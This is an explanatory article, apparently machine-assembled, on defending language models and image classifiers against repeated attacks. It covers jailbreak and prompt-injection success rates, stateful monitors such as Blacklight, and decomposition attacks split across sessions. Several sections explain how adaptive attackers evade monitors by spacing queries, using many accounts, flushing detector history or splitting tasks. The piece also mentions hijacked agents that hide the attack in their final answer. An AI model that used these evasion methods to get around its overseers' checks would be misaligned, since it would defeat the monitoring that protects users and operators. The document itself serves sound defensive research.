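# Defending AI systems against attackers who can try again: monitoring, randomisation and rotation

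## What changes when an attacker can try again?

Companies that offer AI language models to the public add safeguards to stop the models from giving harmful help or taking actions the user did not want. Developers may train a model to refuse certain requests, or add a filter, a separate program that blocks suspicious questions and answers. Someone who wants to get past these safeguards can usually try more than once. Researchers study how well safeguards withstand repeated attempts, and whether the repetition can also help the defender, who may see the failed attempts and can change the defence between attempts.

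A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, and the attacker is the person who types it. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. They hide instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a code file, hoping to override what the user or operator asked. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models with access to tools such as an email account or a command line, because a deceived agent can act as well as talk. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 account of tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to the way developers build agents. The model receives the operator's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data as one input, with no clear line between them.

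Each request is handled by a configuration, which is a specific combination of model version, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), sampling settings (which control how random the model's choice of words is) and filters. If the configuration stays the same between requests, what an attacker learns from one request still applies to the next.

### The advantage of moving second

A defender normally has to commit first. The operator picks a model, writes the system prompt, switches on the filters and opens the service before the attacker chooses what to send. The attacker-second advantage is the benefit of choosing an attack after the defence is in place. Adaptive attackers, who know or learn how the defence works and change their attacks accordingly, gain the most from it.

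Researchers who propose a defence have often tested it only against a stock of older attacks and reported how few got through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods tuned to each one. They bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. CAISI's testers found the same effect on a smaller scale, using an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of late 2024. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The strongest new attack that the testers developed for that model worked 81% of the time, on user tasks they had not used while developing it.

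These results don't show how much effort an attacker needs to gain this advantage. Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all, not how hard it was to defeat. All their methods, including the human one, run as a loop in which the attacker proposes some inputs, observes how the defence responds, keeps what came closest and revises it. One well-known automatic method of this kind makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to tune a single short string. An attacker who has a private copy of the model can run those queries unobserved, but otherwise has to send them to the defender.

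### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, which can mean either the share of individual attempts that succeed or the share of attacked tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. A simple formula links the two.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

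1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 9.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. It reaches 50% at the 69th attempt. If the defender improves the safeguard tenfold, to p = 0.1%, the attacker needs a thousand attempts to reach 63%. Improving a fixed safeguard therefore increases the number of attempts an attacker needs in proportion to the improvement. How much protection this provides depends on the resources each attempt requires.

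A 1% failure rate may be tolerable in one-shot use, where the attacker gets a single attempt and the defender judges a single interaction. The risk accumulates in a repeated-run deployment, a system that handles many requests or runs the same workflow many times. If an agent reads a hostile text once a day and has a 1% chance of obeying it each time, it has a 26% chance of obeying at least once within a month and a 97% chance within a year. The attacker does not need to change the text between attempts. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same agent can ignore an instruction on one run and follow it on the next.

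### Uneven difficulty slows the attacker down

In practice, p varies between tasks. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time on half of a set of tasks and never works on the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is again 1%, but after a hundred attempts on each task the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of them, rather than the 63% given by the formula, because the easier tasks tend to fall early and leave the harder ones. Further attempts cannot raise the figure above 50%.

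Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, that chance fell far more slowly for most models, because a minority of requests had a tiny probability of success on each attempt and were likely to keep failing even after many attempts. One model, Llama 3 8B, was jailbroken on every request within the attempt budget and showed no such slowdown.

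Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the observation into a forecasting rule. They assume that the values of p across tasks follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of tasks on which the attacker has not succeeded after N attempts is then roughly C × N^(−α) when N is large, where C is a constant and α depends on how many very hard tasks the set contains. A small α means slow progress for the attacker. From 100 attempts per task, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error below two percentage points, compared with about twelve for a simpler method. They also found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method was weaker than another on a single attempt but stronger by the fifteenth, so a test that allows only one attempt can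 give the wrong impression of which threat is worse.

Published tests of prompt injection show that success rates rise with repeated attempts. CAISI chose five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address up to stealing and deleting a user's files, and repeated each attack 25 times against its Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had been equally easy, 25 attempts would have raised it to practically 100%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this later model, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within a hundred. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives newer figures, from July 2026. The last column below applies the formula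 to each one-attempt rate.

| Model tested | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula, equal and independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% within 25 | about 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
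| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The rows come from different sets of tasks and attacks, so they do not show a clear trend from model to model. Within each row, repeated attempts multiply the risk, but by less than the formula predicts. The average can still understate the risk to an operator whose workflow is one of the easy targets. In the invented example above, that operator faces an 87% chance of at least one successful attack in a hundred attempts.

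The best models have become much harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Other current models are much more vulnerable. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than a year earlier, the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when given ten attempts.

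### Learning speeds the attacker up

An attacker who studies each failure before trying again should do better than one whose chance of success is the same on every try. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested attackers of the first kind in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They set language models to attack other language models in 21 scenarios, such as planting a forged score in the material for a paper review or coaxing out a password. The attacking model saw all its earlier attempts and the replies to them, but the defending model saw only the current attempt. When only the first round counted, attackers succeeded in 0 to 1% of contests, depending on the defending model. Within fifteen rounds they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conference abstract gives a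 slightly higher range, 8.3 to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising at round fifteen, where the researchers stopped to save computing costs.

That rise does not by itself prove that the attackers learned. A constant success rate of about 0.55% per round would also produce 7.9% after fifteen rounds, and about one time in six it would produce no first-round success in the 315 contests against Opus 4.6. A smaller experiment on three of the scenarios gives better evidence. Jain and colleagues gave all attackers fifteen attempts but let only some of them see their earlier attempts. Attackers who could see them won 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't won none of 36. With so few contests, the true rate for the second group could be as high as 10%, but the difference is far too large to put down to luck.

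*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger set of attacks on agents, from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of the attack in its final answer. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

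Successful attacks in the competition accumulated at a roughly steady rate. Participants did not run out of working attacks, and their success rate did not climb continuously, although for several models it jumped, possibly because someone found a productive approach that others could reuse. A steady 0.5% success rate is a good result for the defender on a single attempt, but over the roughly 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 it comes to about sixty successes.

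### Two kinds of repeated attack

Unlike many real attackers, the participants saw the conversation they were about to disrupt, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could read the agent's response and try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. How far a real attacker falls short of that bound depends on which of two positions the attacker is in.

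One attacker uses an account to seek help that a company does not want to give from a hosted model, which runs on the company's servers. The attacker sees within seconds whether the model answered or refused. This allow/block feedback is enough to guide the search for a request that works, and the text of the reply adds more information. Attempts take little effort and can follow one another quickly, but the company can record each one and the account name used.

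The other attacker plants text for an agent that runs the same workflow every day, such as sorting incoming email or reviewing code changes. If the workflow runs once a day, the attacker gets one attempt a day, unless they can reach many similar agents at once. They also get little feedback. They may learn of a success when a stolen file arrives, but a failure produces only silence, which could also mean that the agent never opened the message. The user is the victim and has no reason to hide anything from the defender, but the attacker needs no account with the company that runs the model, so there may be no customer to suspend.

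An attacker who plants injections can also build an agent similar to the target, test an injection on it in private and plant only the version that works. CAISI's results suggest that the copy need not be close, because attacks that its testers developed in a simulated office environment also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments. The defender may therefore be unable to see many of this attacker's attempts.

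### What repetition gives the defender

At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who works only through the defender's own system fails an average of 99 times before the first success, and each failure is a chance to notice that someone is looking for a way in. A defence that judges each interaction separately discards this information. Jain and colleagues gave the defending model a memory of earlier rounds and left the attacker's instructions unchanged. Attackers won 31 of 54 contests against the defender without memory and 17 of 54 against the defender with it. The defender in this experiment knew that all the attempts came from the same source, which a real operator would have to work out.

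The defender can also change the system between attempts. An operator can choose the configuration at random for each request, so that an attacker cannot be sure the next attempt will face the same defence as the last. Or the operator can replace the configuration after a time, so that what the attacker has learned becomes out of date. Both measures help only if attacks that work on one configuration tend to fail on another, and the evidence for this from the same benchmark is mixed. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs and found that they worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had first beaten, and in 12% of trials against the other two models. But sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Switching to a weaker model may therefore let an attack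 succeed that the stronger one would have stopped.

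## Can a monitor recognise the search for a working attack?

A monitor is a program that checks the traffic to a model and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A stateless monitor checks each interaction on its own. A stateful monitor also uses earlier interactions, from one account or from all traffic, so it can detect patterns that no single request reveals.

An attacker who searches by trial and error tends to produce two such patterns. They keep revising the same attempt, so their requests resemble one another, and they collect many refusals because most attempts fail. Researchers have studied resemblance in most detail on image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture. That work is several years older than today's language models, but it shows what happens once attackers know about the monitor.

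### Measuring how alike the queries are

The attacks in this research aim to produce an adversarial example, an image with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the classifier label it wrongly. An attacker who cannot look inside the model searches for one by submitting an image, reading the label, altering the image and submitting it again. This can take thousands of near-identical queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes detecting this search instead of judging each image on its own.

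Chen and colleagues' detector first uses a neural network to encode each queried image as 256 numbers. They trained the network to give similar numbers to a picture and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it, and very different numbers to different pictures. Comparing raw pixels would work less well, because a small shift changes almost every pixel even though the picture still shows the same object.

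The detector then finds the 50 earlier queries from the same account that are closest to the new one and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The operator cancels the account, and the detector clears its history of that account's queries.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses the same detector against attackers who make someone else's classifier do a different job. The paper explains the detector with a small example that uses three neighbours instead of 50. The detector stores the first three queries. When the fourth arrives, it averages the distances from that query to the other three. If the distances are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the threshold is 1, the average is 0.6, so the detector raises an alarm and clears its history. If the average were above 1, the detector would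 keep all four queries and compare the fifth with its three nearest neighbours among them. Each alarm uses up at least four queries, so ten queries can cause at most two alarms.

The threshold determines the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests or users that a defence wrongly flags. Chen and colleagues set it so that 0.1% of their training images, sent in random order, would cause an alarm. They then ran two existing attacks unmodified. Both always succeeded eventually, but one set off an average of 288 alarms over about 14,700 queries, and the other 6,377 over about 325,200. With 50 neighbours there can be at most one alarm per 51 queries, so both attacks set off the alarm almost as often as possible.

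Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector and disguised each query to look less like the others. The best disguise cut alarms to 97 per successful attack, and the attack worked 76% of the time. Against a simpler detector that compared raw pixels, the same disguise caused only 12 alarms. Because the attacker loses an account with every alarm, they took these counts as the number of accounts an attacker would need.

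### Comparing queries across all traffic

A detector that tracks each account separately has no history to use when an attacker opens a new one. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested Chen's detector against attackers who carried on after each alarm, and between 78% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. The detector flagged fewer than 2% of the attackers' queries, because its design allows at most one alarm per 51 queries.

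Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues proposed instead, keeps a single store of past queries for all users. To make comparisons fast, it reduces each image to a fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes.
2. It takes every run of 20 consecutive values. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It puts each run through a hash function, which produces a random-looking number that nobody can feasibly turn back into pixels.
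4. It sorts these numbers and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

Two images that differ in only a few places share most of their runs, and therefore most of the numbers in their fingerprints. Blacklight rejects a new image if it shares more than 25 of its 50 numbers with any earlier image. The operator mixes a secret value into the hash function, so an attacker cannot predict which parts of an image the fingerprint will include.

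An attacker with a thousand accounts still has to send near-copies of one image, and Blacklight rejects them whichever account they come from. It also doesn't need to ban anyone, so an honest user who triggers a false alarm loses one answer rather than the account.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four sets of images. It detected every attack, usually within 2 to 7 queries, although detection took 19 to 48 queries for one method that starts from a very different image. The false positive rate was below 0.1%, and none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Attackers who added noise to their query images or rotated them sometimes made the classifier give a wrong label, but Blacklight had detected all of those attacks.

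A detector can't remember queries forever, and a patient attacker can exploit that. Li and colleagues assumed that an operator would empty Blacklight's store once a day. With the fastest method they tested, an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next daily reset would have needed about three years. One version of Chen's detector remembers only the last 10,000 queries, so an attacker could push suspicious queries out of its history by sending harmless ones. Chen and colleagues estimated that this would raise the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to about $1,500 at the rates of the time.

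### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A stricter detector catches more attacks but also flags more harmless queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, worked out upper limits on how well such a detector can do. In the simplest case each image is a single number. The detector rounds it to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if an earlier query rounded to the same value. The attacker takes a harmless image and adds random shifts whose typical size (their standard deviation) is β. Then

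detection rate ≤ 1 − q × (1 − false positive rate)

Here q is the chance that a random shift is larger than 0.5, the distance a query in the middle of a rounding interval must move to leave it. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, if β is 0.25, q is 4.6% and the detector can catch at most 95% of the shifted queries. If β is 1, q is 62% and the limit drops to 38%. The limit also drops if the operator requires a lower false positive rate.

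Hooda and colleagues proved a more general limit for realistic images. This limit is higher when harmless queries are naturally far apart, and lower when the attacker spaces queries more widely. Experiments with Blacklight and a similar detector, on up to a million images, showed the same pattern.

However, an attacker learns less from widely spaced queries. The attacker sends similar images to find out which small change brings the classifier closer to a mistake, and queries that are far apart give a poorer estimate. In the same experiments, attackers who spaced their queries more widely were harder to detect but made less progress with each step. The theory does not show whether an attacker can find a spacing wide enough to avoid detection but narrow enough to be useful.

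Feng, Fawaz and colleagues found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) that attackers can evade detectors that look for similar queries. Each rejection reveals something about which queries the defence counts as similar, and their attackers used this to adjust how far apart their queries lay. They tested four detectors, including Chen's and Blacklight. Attack success rates against the best defences rose from almost 0% to almost 100%.

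Tightening Blacklight's threshold raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack method still succeeded more than 63% of the time. One method that needed about 900 queries against an undefended classifier needed about 1,500 against Blacklight. The extra queries would have cost an attacker between less than $1 and about $18, depending on the method. An attacker did not need a careful search to get past Chen's detector, because newer attack methods use so few queries that 2 to 21 accounts were enough.

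Chen's and Li's teams had each tested their defence against attackers who knew about it, and concluded that it withstood them. The attacks in these tests were too weak, and Nasr and colleagues later found the same problem in the original tests of defences for language models.

### Harmless queries that look alike

The low false positive rates come from streams of unrelated pictures. Chen and colleagues set their threshold on randomly ordered training images, and Li and colleagues used standard test images. Real users send less varied pictures. For example, a security camera that sends a still every few seconds produces near-copies all day. Because Blacklight compares queries across all accounts, two strangers who submit the same popular picture could also trigger it.

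*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tries to separate such streams from attacks by adding a second check. The detector first groups similar queries, using a fingerprint with more secret randomness than Blacklight's, and then examines the model's output scores, which express its confidence in each label. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores drift as the search advances. The scores for stills of an unchanging street should fluctuate without a trend. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the detector tracks the score of the first query's label and applies a standard statistical test for correlation between successive values.

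Lee and colleagues compared the new detector with Blacklight on 100 sequences of each kind, with 50 queries per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged, first for a classifier of small images and then for one of larger images.

| Kind of sequence | Blacklight, original settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
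| Unrelated images | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One image with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With its original settings, Blacklight could hardly tell a camera's queries from an attacker's. Tuning removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then missed about half of the attacks. The new detector made no mistakes on these sequences. In a second test, which mixed attacks into harmless traffic, Lee and colleagues report false positive rates of up to 9%, depending on the attack. They define that rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so it isn't comparable with the figures above for Blacklight and Chen's detector.

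There is less evidence that the new detector would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Lee and colleagues ran the 2023 attack by Feng's team against the similarity check alone, on 20 images from each set, and it never succeeded. But their version of the attack also never succeeded against Blacklight on small images, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two methods, so it may have been a weaker attack. Nobody in this experiment tried to hide the trend in the scores. Harmless streams can also have trends. For example, a camera filming a street at dusk might well produce scores that drift.

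### Attacks that leave no queries

No monitor can detect a search that takes place somewhere else. An attacker can find an adversarial example on a substitute model and send only the finished image to the target, just as they can test prompt injections on a private copy of an agent. Chen's and Li's teams both say their detectors cannot stop this.

Both suggest combining the detector with a classifier trained to resist such images, and Chen and colleagues tested this. Prepared attacks that aimed for any wrong label fooled the ordinary classifier 59% or 74% of the time, depending on the method, but fooled the specially trained one 14% to 16% of the time. The training also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%, so honest users would get wrong answers nearly twice as often.

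Attackers can also develop most of an attack in private and finish it on the target. Zheng and colleagues found that this reduced the number of queries and made their detector less effective, though they still judged the detector a useful deterrent.

Jain and colleagues found a 12% success rate when they replayed attacks on other language models, which gives a rough idea of how many attempts an attacker might need. If an attacker had a stock of prepared attacks and each worked with that probability, independently of the rest, the first success would take about eight attempts on average. A detector that needs 50 stored queries before it can flag an attack would usually be too late.

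### What carries over to language models

Image attacks produce near-copies because the final image has to look like the original. Chen and colleagues point out that the search would not produce them without this requirement. Their classifier got 8% of ordinary images wrong, so an attacker who wanted any mistake could send unrelated images and expect one within about 13 attempts. Someone looking for a jailbreak has much of the same freedom, because the reply must contain the help they want but the request can have almost any wording, length or language.

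A monitor can still recognise some searches by their similar wording. The automatic method that tunes one short string over 256,000 queries leaves the rest of the request unchanged, so its queries are near-copies. Programs that detect plagiarism and spam have long used fingerprints like Blacklight's on text. Li and colleagues left language to future work in 2020. Feng and colleagues cite a claim that Blacklight perfectly detects one attack on text classifiers that replaces words with synonyms. An attacker who plants the same prompt injection in thousands of inboxes is sending copies, as a spammer does, and a monitor should be able to match them.

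But harmless traffic to a language model is at least as repetitive as camera footage. An app may send the same page of instructions with every customer's question, and a chat program typically resends the whole conversation with each new message. A monitor that compared meaning instead of wording would be harder to fool by rephrasing, but it could also flag honest users, because thousands of them ask about the same medicine or error message.

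Refusals are a stronger signal, because someone searching for a way past a filter has to trigger it. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and the operator investigates any account with five flags in its last hundred requests. If the errors are independent, an honest user has about a one in 14 million chance of reaching five flags in a hundred requests. An attacker whose attempts trigger the filter half the time has a 99% chance of reaching five flags within twenty attempts.

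In practice the errors are not independent, because they fall mostly on people whose work sounds dangerous, such as virologists and security researchers. If the filter flags 5% of a virologist's requests, that user has a 56% chance of getting at least five flags in a hundred requests. As in the camera problem, the monitor misclassifies an honest user's steady habit as an attack.

Attackers can also trigger fewer blocks by sending queries that are less likely to be blocked, but they then learn less from each answer and need far more queries. An answer that is equally likely to be "allowed" or "blocked" carries one bit of information. If the filter blocks only 1% of an attacker's queries, each answer carries about 0.08 bits on average. Even an ideal search based on allow/block feedback alone would then need about twelve times as many queries to learn the same amount, though it would cause about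 a quarter as many blocks.

A search for a working attack can take many queries. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an automated search had succeeded against two deployed classifiers that screen requests to language models, using over 600,000 queries each time. The study recommended monitoring across traffic. A filter that blocked only 1% of the queries in such a search would still block over 6,000.

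To count those requests together, the operator needs linkage, the ability to tell that separate requests come from the same actor. Blacklight did not need linkage because it could connect queries by the similarity of their images. Operators usually count refusals per account, so an attacker with many accounts can keep each count low. Counting refusals across the whole service avoids that problem but makes the attacker hard to distinguish from the false alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service that handles ten million harmless requests a day produces 10,000 false alarms daily.

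An operator could combine the two signals by looking for groups of similar requests, from any accounts, with an unusually high refusal rate. An app's repeated instructions would form a large group with few refusals, and a virologist's flagged questions would be less alike than successive versions of one attack. Such a monitor would still miss an attacker who splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, because the filter would not refuse them.

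## Can a monitor recognise a harmful task split across sessions?

In a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that a school gives its pupils a homework program that may explain and correct but must not write essays. A pupil could in effect get an essay from it by asking for three causes of a war on Monday, an example of each on Tuesday, a good opening sentence on Wednesday and help joining some paragraphs on Thursday.

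Honest pupils send the same requests as the cheat. A stateless monitor has to treat identical requests identically, so it can block the cheat's question about opening sentences only by refusing everyone who asks it. A more capable stateless monitor would have the same problem, because only the cheat's other requests that week distinguish the cheat from honest pupils. Even those requests are only evidence of cheating, since an honest pupil might ask all four questions and still write the essay alone.

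A stateful monitor can use the other requests if the service can tell that they come from one user. We assume for now that it can. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the good results for such monitors come from tests in which they have access to the whole history.

### How much attackers gain by splitting a task

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker two language models, a weak one without safeguards and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a question into parts, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model combines the answers. The test used 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and that safety-trained Claude models refused.

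GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused almost all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Splitting had no such advantage against models that refused less. It also helps less when the attacker already has a capable model. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that anyone can download, got 73% right both alone and with GPT-5's help.

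Splitting a harmful task across separate sessions makes the attack more effective because the model cannot see the earlier requests. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful tasks already divided into steps. Attackers obtained at least half of what they needed in 18.7% of runs when they sent all the steps in one prompt, 26% when they spread them over one conversation and 37.4% when they sent each step in its own session. For two of the models, the separation made little difference.

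Brown and colleagues then tested whether a filter could recognise the parts one at a time. They measured this by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, Meta's filter model, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. After training on examples of both, it reached 0.89 on jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on the parts.

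### Keeping the most suspicious requests

The simplest stateful monitor is a rolling window, in which a language model reads as many of the user's latest requests as fit into its input and judges them together. Brown and colleagues assumed room for 30 requests. An attacker can then keep any two parts of the task from appearing in the window together by sending 30 harmless requests between one part and the next.

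Their alternative, a buffer, selects requests by suspicion instead of age:

1. The trained version of Llama Guard scores each request on its own.
2. The system stores the 30 highest-scoring requests that each user has ever sent.
3. When a new request arrives, a second model, the judge, reads the stored requests together, starting with the most suspicious, and decides whether the user is pursuing a harmful task.
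4. If the judge decides that the user is, the service refuses that user's further requests.

With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Storing the right requests therefore helps little unless the judge can work out what they achieve together.

Even so, only 12% to 19% of the buffer's flags were correct when Brown and colleagues set it to catch 90% or 99% of attackers. That share hardly changed as more harmless prompts were mixed in, whereas for flags on single prompts it fell from 16% to below 1%. But the buffer's stable share means little if these figures come from the histories the paper describes, which contain at most 400 prompts each. At one harmful prompt in a thousand, at least two thirds of the supposed attackers would have sent no harmful prompts,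 and the monitor could catch 90% of the attackers only by flagging users who had done nothing suspicious.

The design also depends on each part of the task looking somewhat more suspicious than most harmless requests. If a user makes 400 requests and four belong to an attack, all four stay in the buffer only if at most 26 of the 396 harmless requests score higher than the lowest-scoring of the four. An AUC of 0.76 means that, on average, 24% of harmless requests score higher than a given part, or about 95 of the 396, so some parts would be missing.

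That estimate is pessimistic for ordinary users, because the harmless prompts in this test were about the same dangerous subjects as the harmful ones. Questions about recipes or spreadsheets should score much lower. However, Brown and colleagues found that splitting a task into smaller parts made each part look more harmless and the final answers more accurate.

### Rereading the conversation after every request

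Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Each time a prompt arrives, a small language model reads all the prompts so far and estimates how likely they are to serve a harmful purpose. It stops the conversation if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Because the monitor keeps every prompt, the choice of what to discard can wait. In the school example, Monday's question would score low, but by Thursday the monitor would be reading a nearly complete plan for an essay.

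According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), Chen's team reported a defence success rate of 93% when they tested the monitor on DecomposedHarm, their own collection of split tasks. An independent test in October 2026 broadly supports that figure. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had a language model act out the DecomposedHarm tasks as an agent with simulated tools. Their sequential monitor reached an AUC of 0.96 and caught 96% of harmful conversations while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. One of the prompts from Chen's team caught 94%.

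These tasks may be easier to recognise than a careful attacker's. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, so many of them must have contained a step that looked harmful on its own. Pramod and colleagues caution that their results don't cover attackers who deliberately try to evade the monitor.

The sequential monitor's first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 17% of harmful conversations. Nearly all the other first alarms came earlier. Many of these came on the user's message just before the first harmful step, which is a good moment to intervene. Others came during preparation that had not yet caused any harm, when an operator would have little evidence against the user.

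The harmful agent tasks in DecomposedHarm have between three and thirteen requests each, few enough for a monitor to reread easily. A user's history over several months may be too long to reread, in which case the operator has to choose between a window, a buffer and some kind of running total.

### Adding up suspicion

A standard running total is the cumulative-sum rule, which engineers use to detect a change in a stream of measurements. After each turn i of a conversation, the monitor updates a total G:

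G(i) = max(0, G(i − 1) + s(i))

The running total G starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. Each turn i adds s(i), the logarithm of the ratio of how common the turn's suspicion score is in attacks to how common it is in harmless conversations. With logarithms to base 2, a score twice as common in attacks adds 1, and a score half as common subtracts 1. The total cannot fall below zero, so a user cannot offset an attack in advance with harmless conversation. If six turns contribute −1, +1, +1, −1, +1 and +1, the total runs 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, and a threshold of 3 produces an alarm at the sixth turn.

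For a given rate of false alarms, this rule's worst-case delay in detecting a change is about as short as any rule can achieve. The guarantee requires the increments to average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins. If every part of a split task looks like an ordinary request, the total stays near zero. Harmless requests sent in between also lower the total, much as they push earlier requests out of a rolling window.

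Pratap and colleagues used this rule in an audit of defences, published in August 2026. They ran 1,000 four-turn attack conversations against each of six freely downloadable models.

| Outcome | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave harmful help | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| Model did not | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |
| All conversations | 829 | 5,171 | 6,000 |

The monitor raised an alarm in 13.8% of conversations. It caught 12.1% of the successful attacks, and the audit reports a false positive rate of 15.1%. At face value, the monitor was no better than chance, since an alarm was slightly less likely when an attack succeeded than when it did not.

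However, the false positive rate counts alarms in every conversation where the model did not give harmful help, including attacks that the model refused, where an alarm would have been correct. Blatant attacks are probably easier for a model to refuse and for a monitor to notice, which could by itself explain why alarms were more common among failed attacks. If an alarm ended the conversation, as it is designed to, one raised in time would have prevented the harm and then counted as a false positive.

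The low detection rate is harder to explain away. Half of the conversations used a scorer that looked for keywords, which cannot recognise a harmful purpose in polite wording. But even if that scorer caught nothing, the other scorer, a language model, would have caught only 24% of its share, assuming the successful attacks were evenly divided between the two.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the cumulative-sum rule, which the auditors chose and Chen's team had not specified. The team's monitor judges all the prompts together, whereas the audit's rule adds up scores for individual turns. Four requests that each score zero therefore total zero, even if anyone reading them together would recognise the essay.

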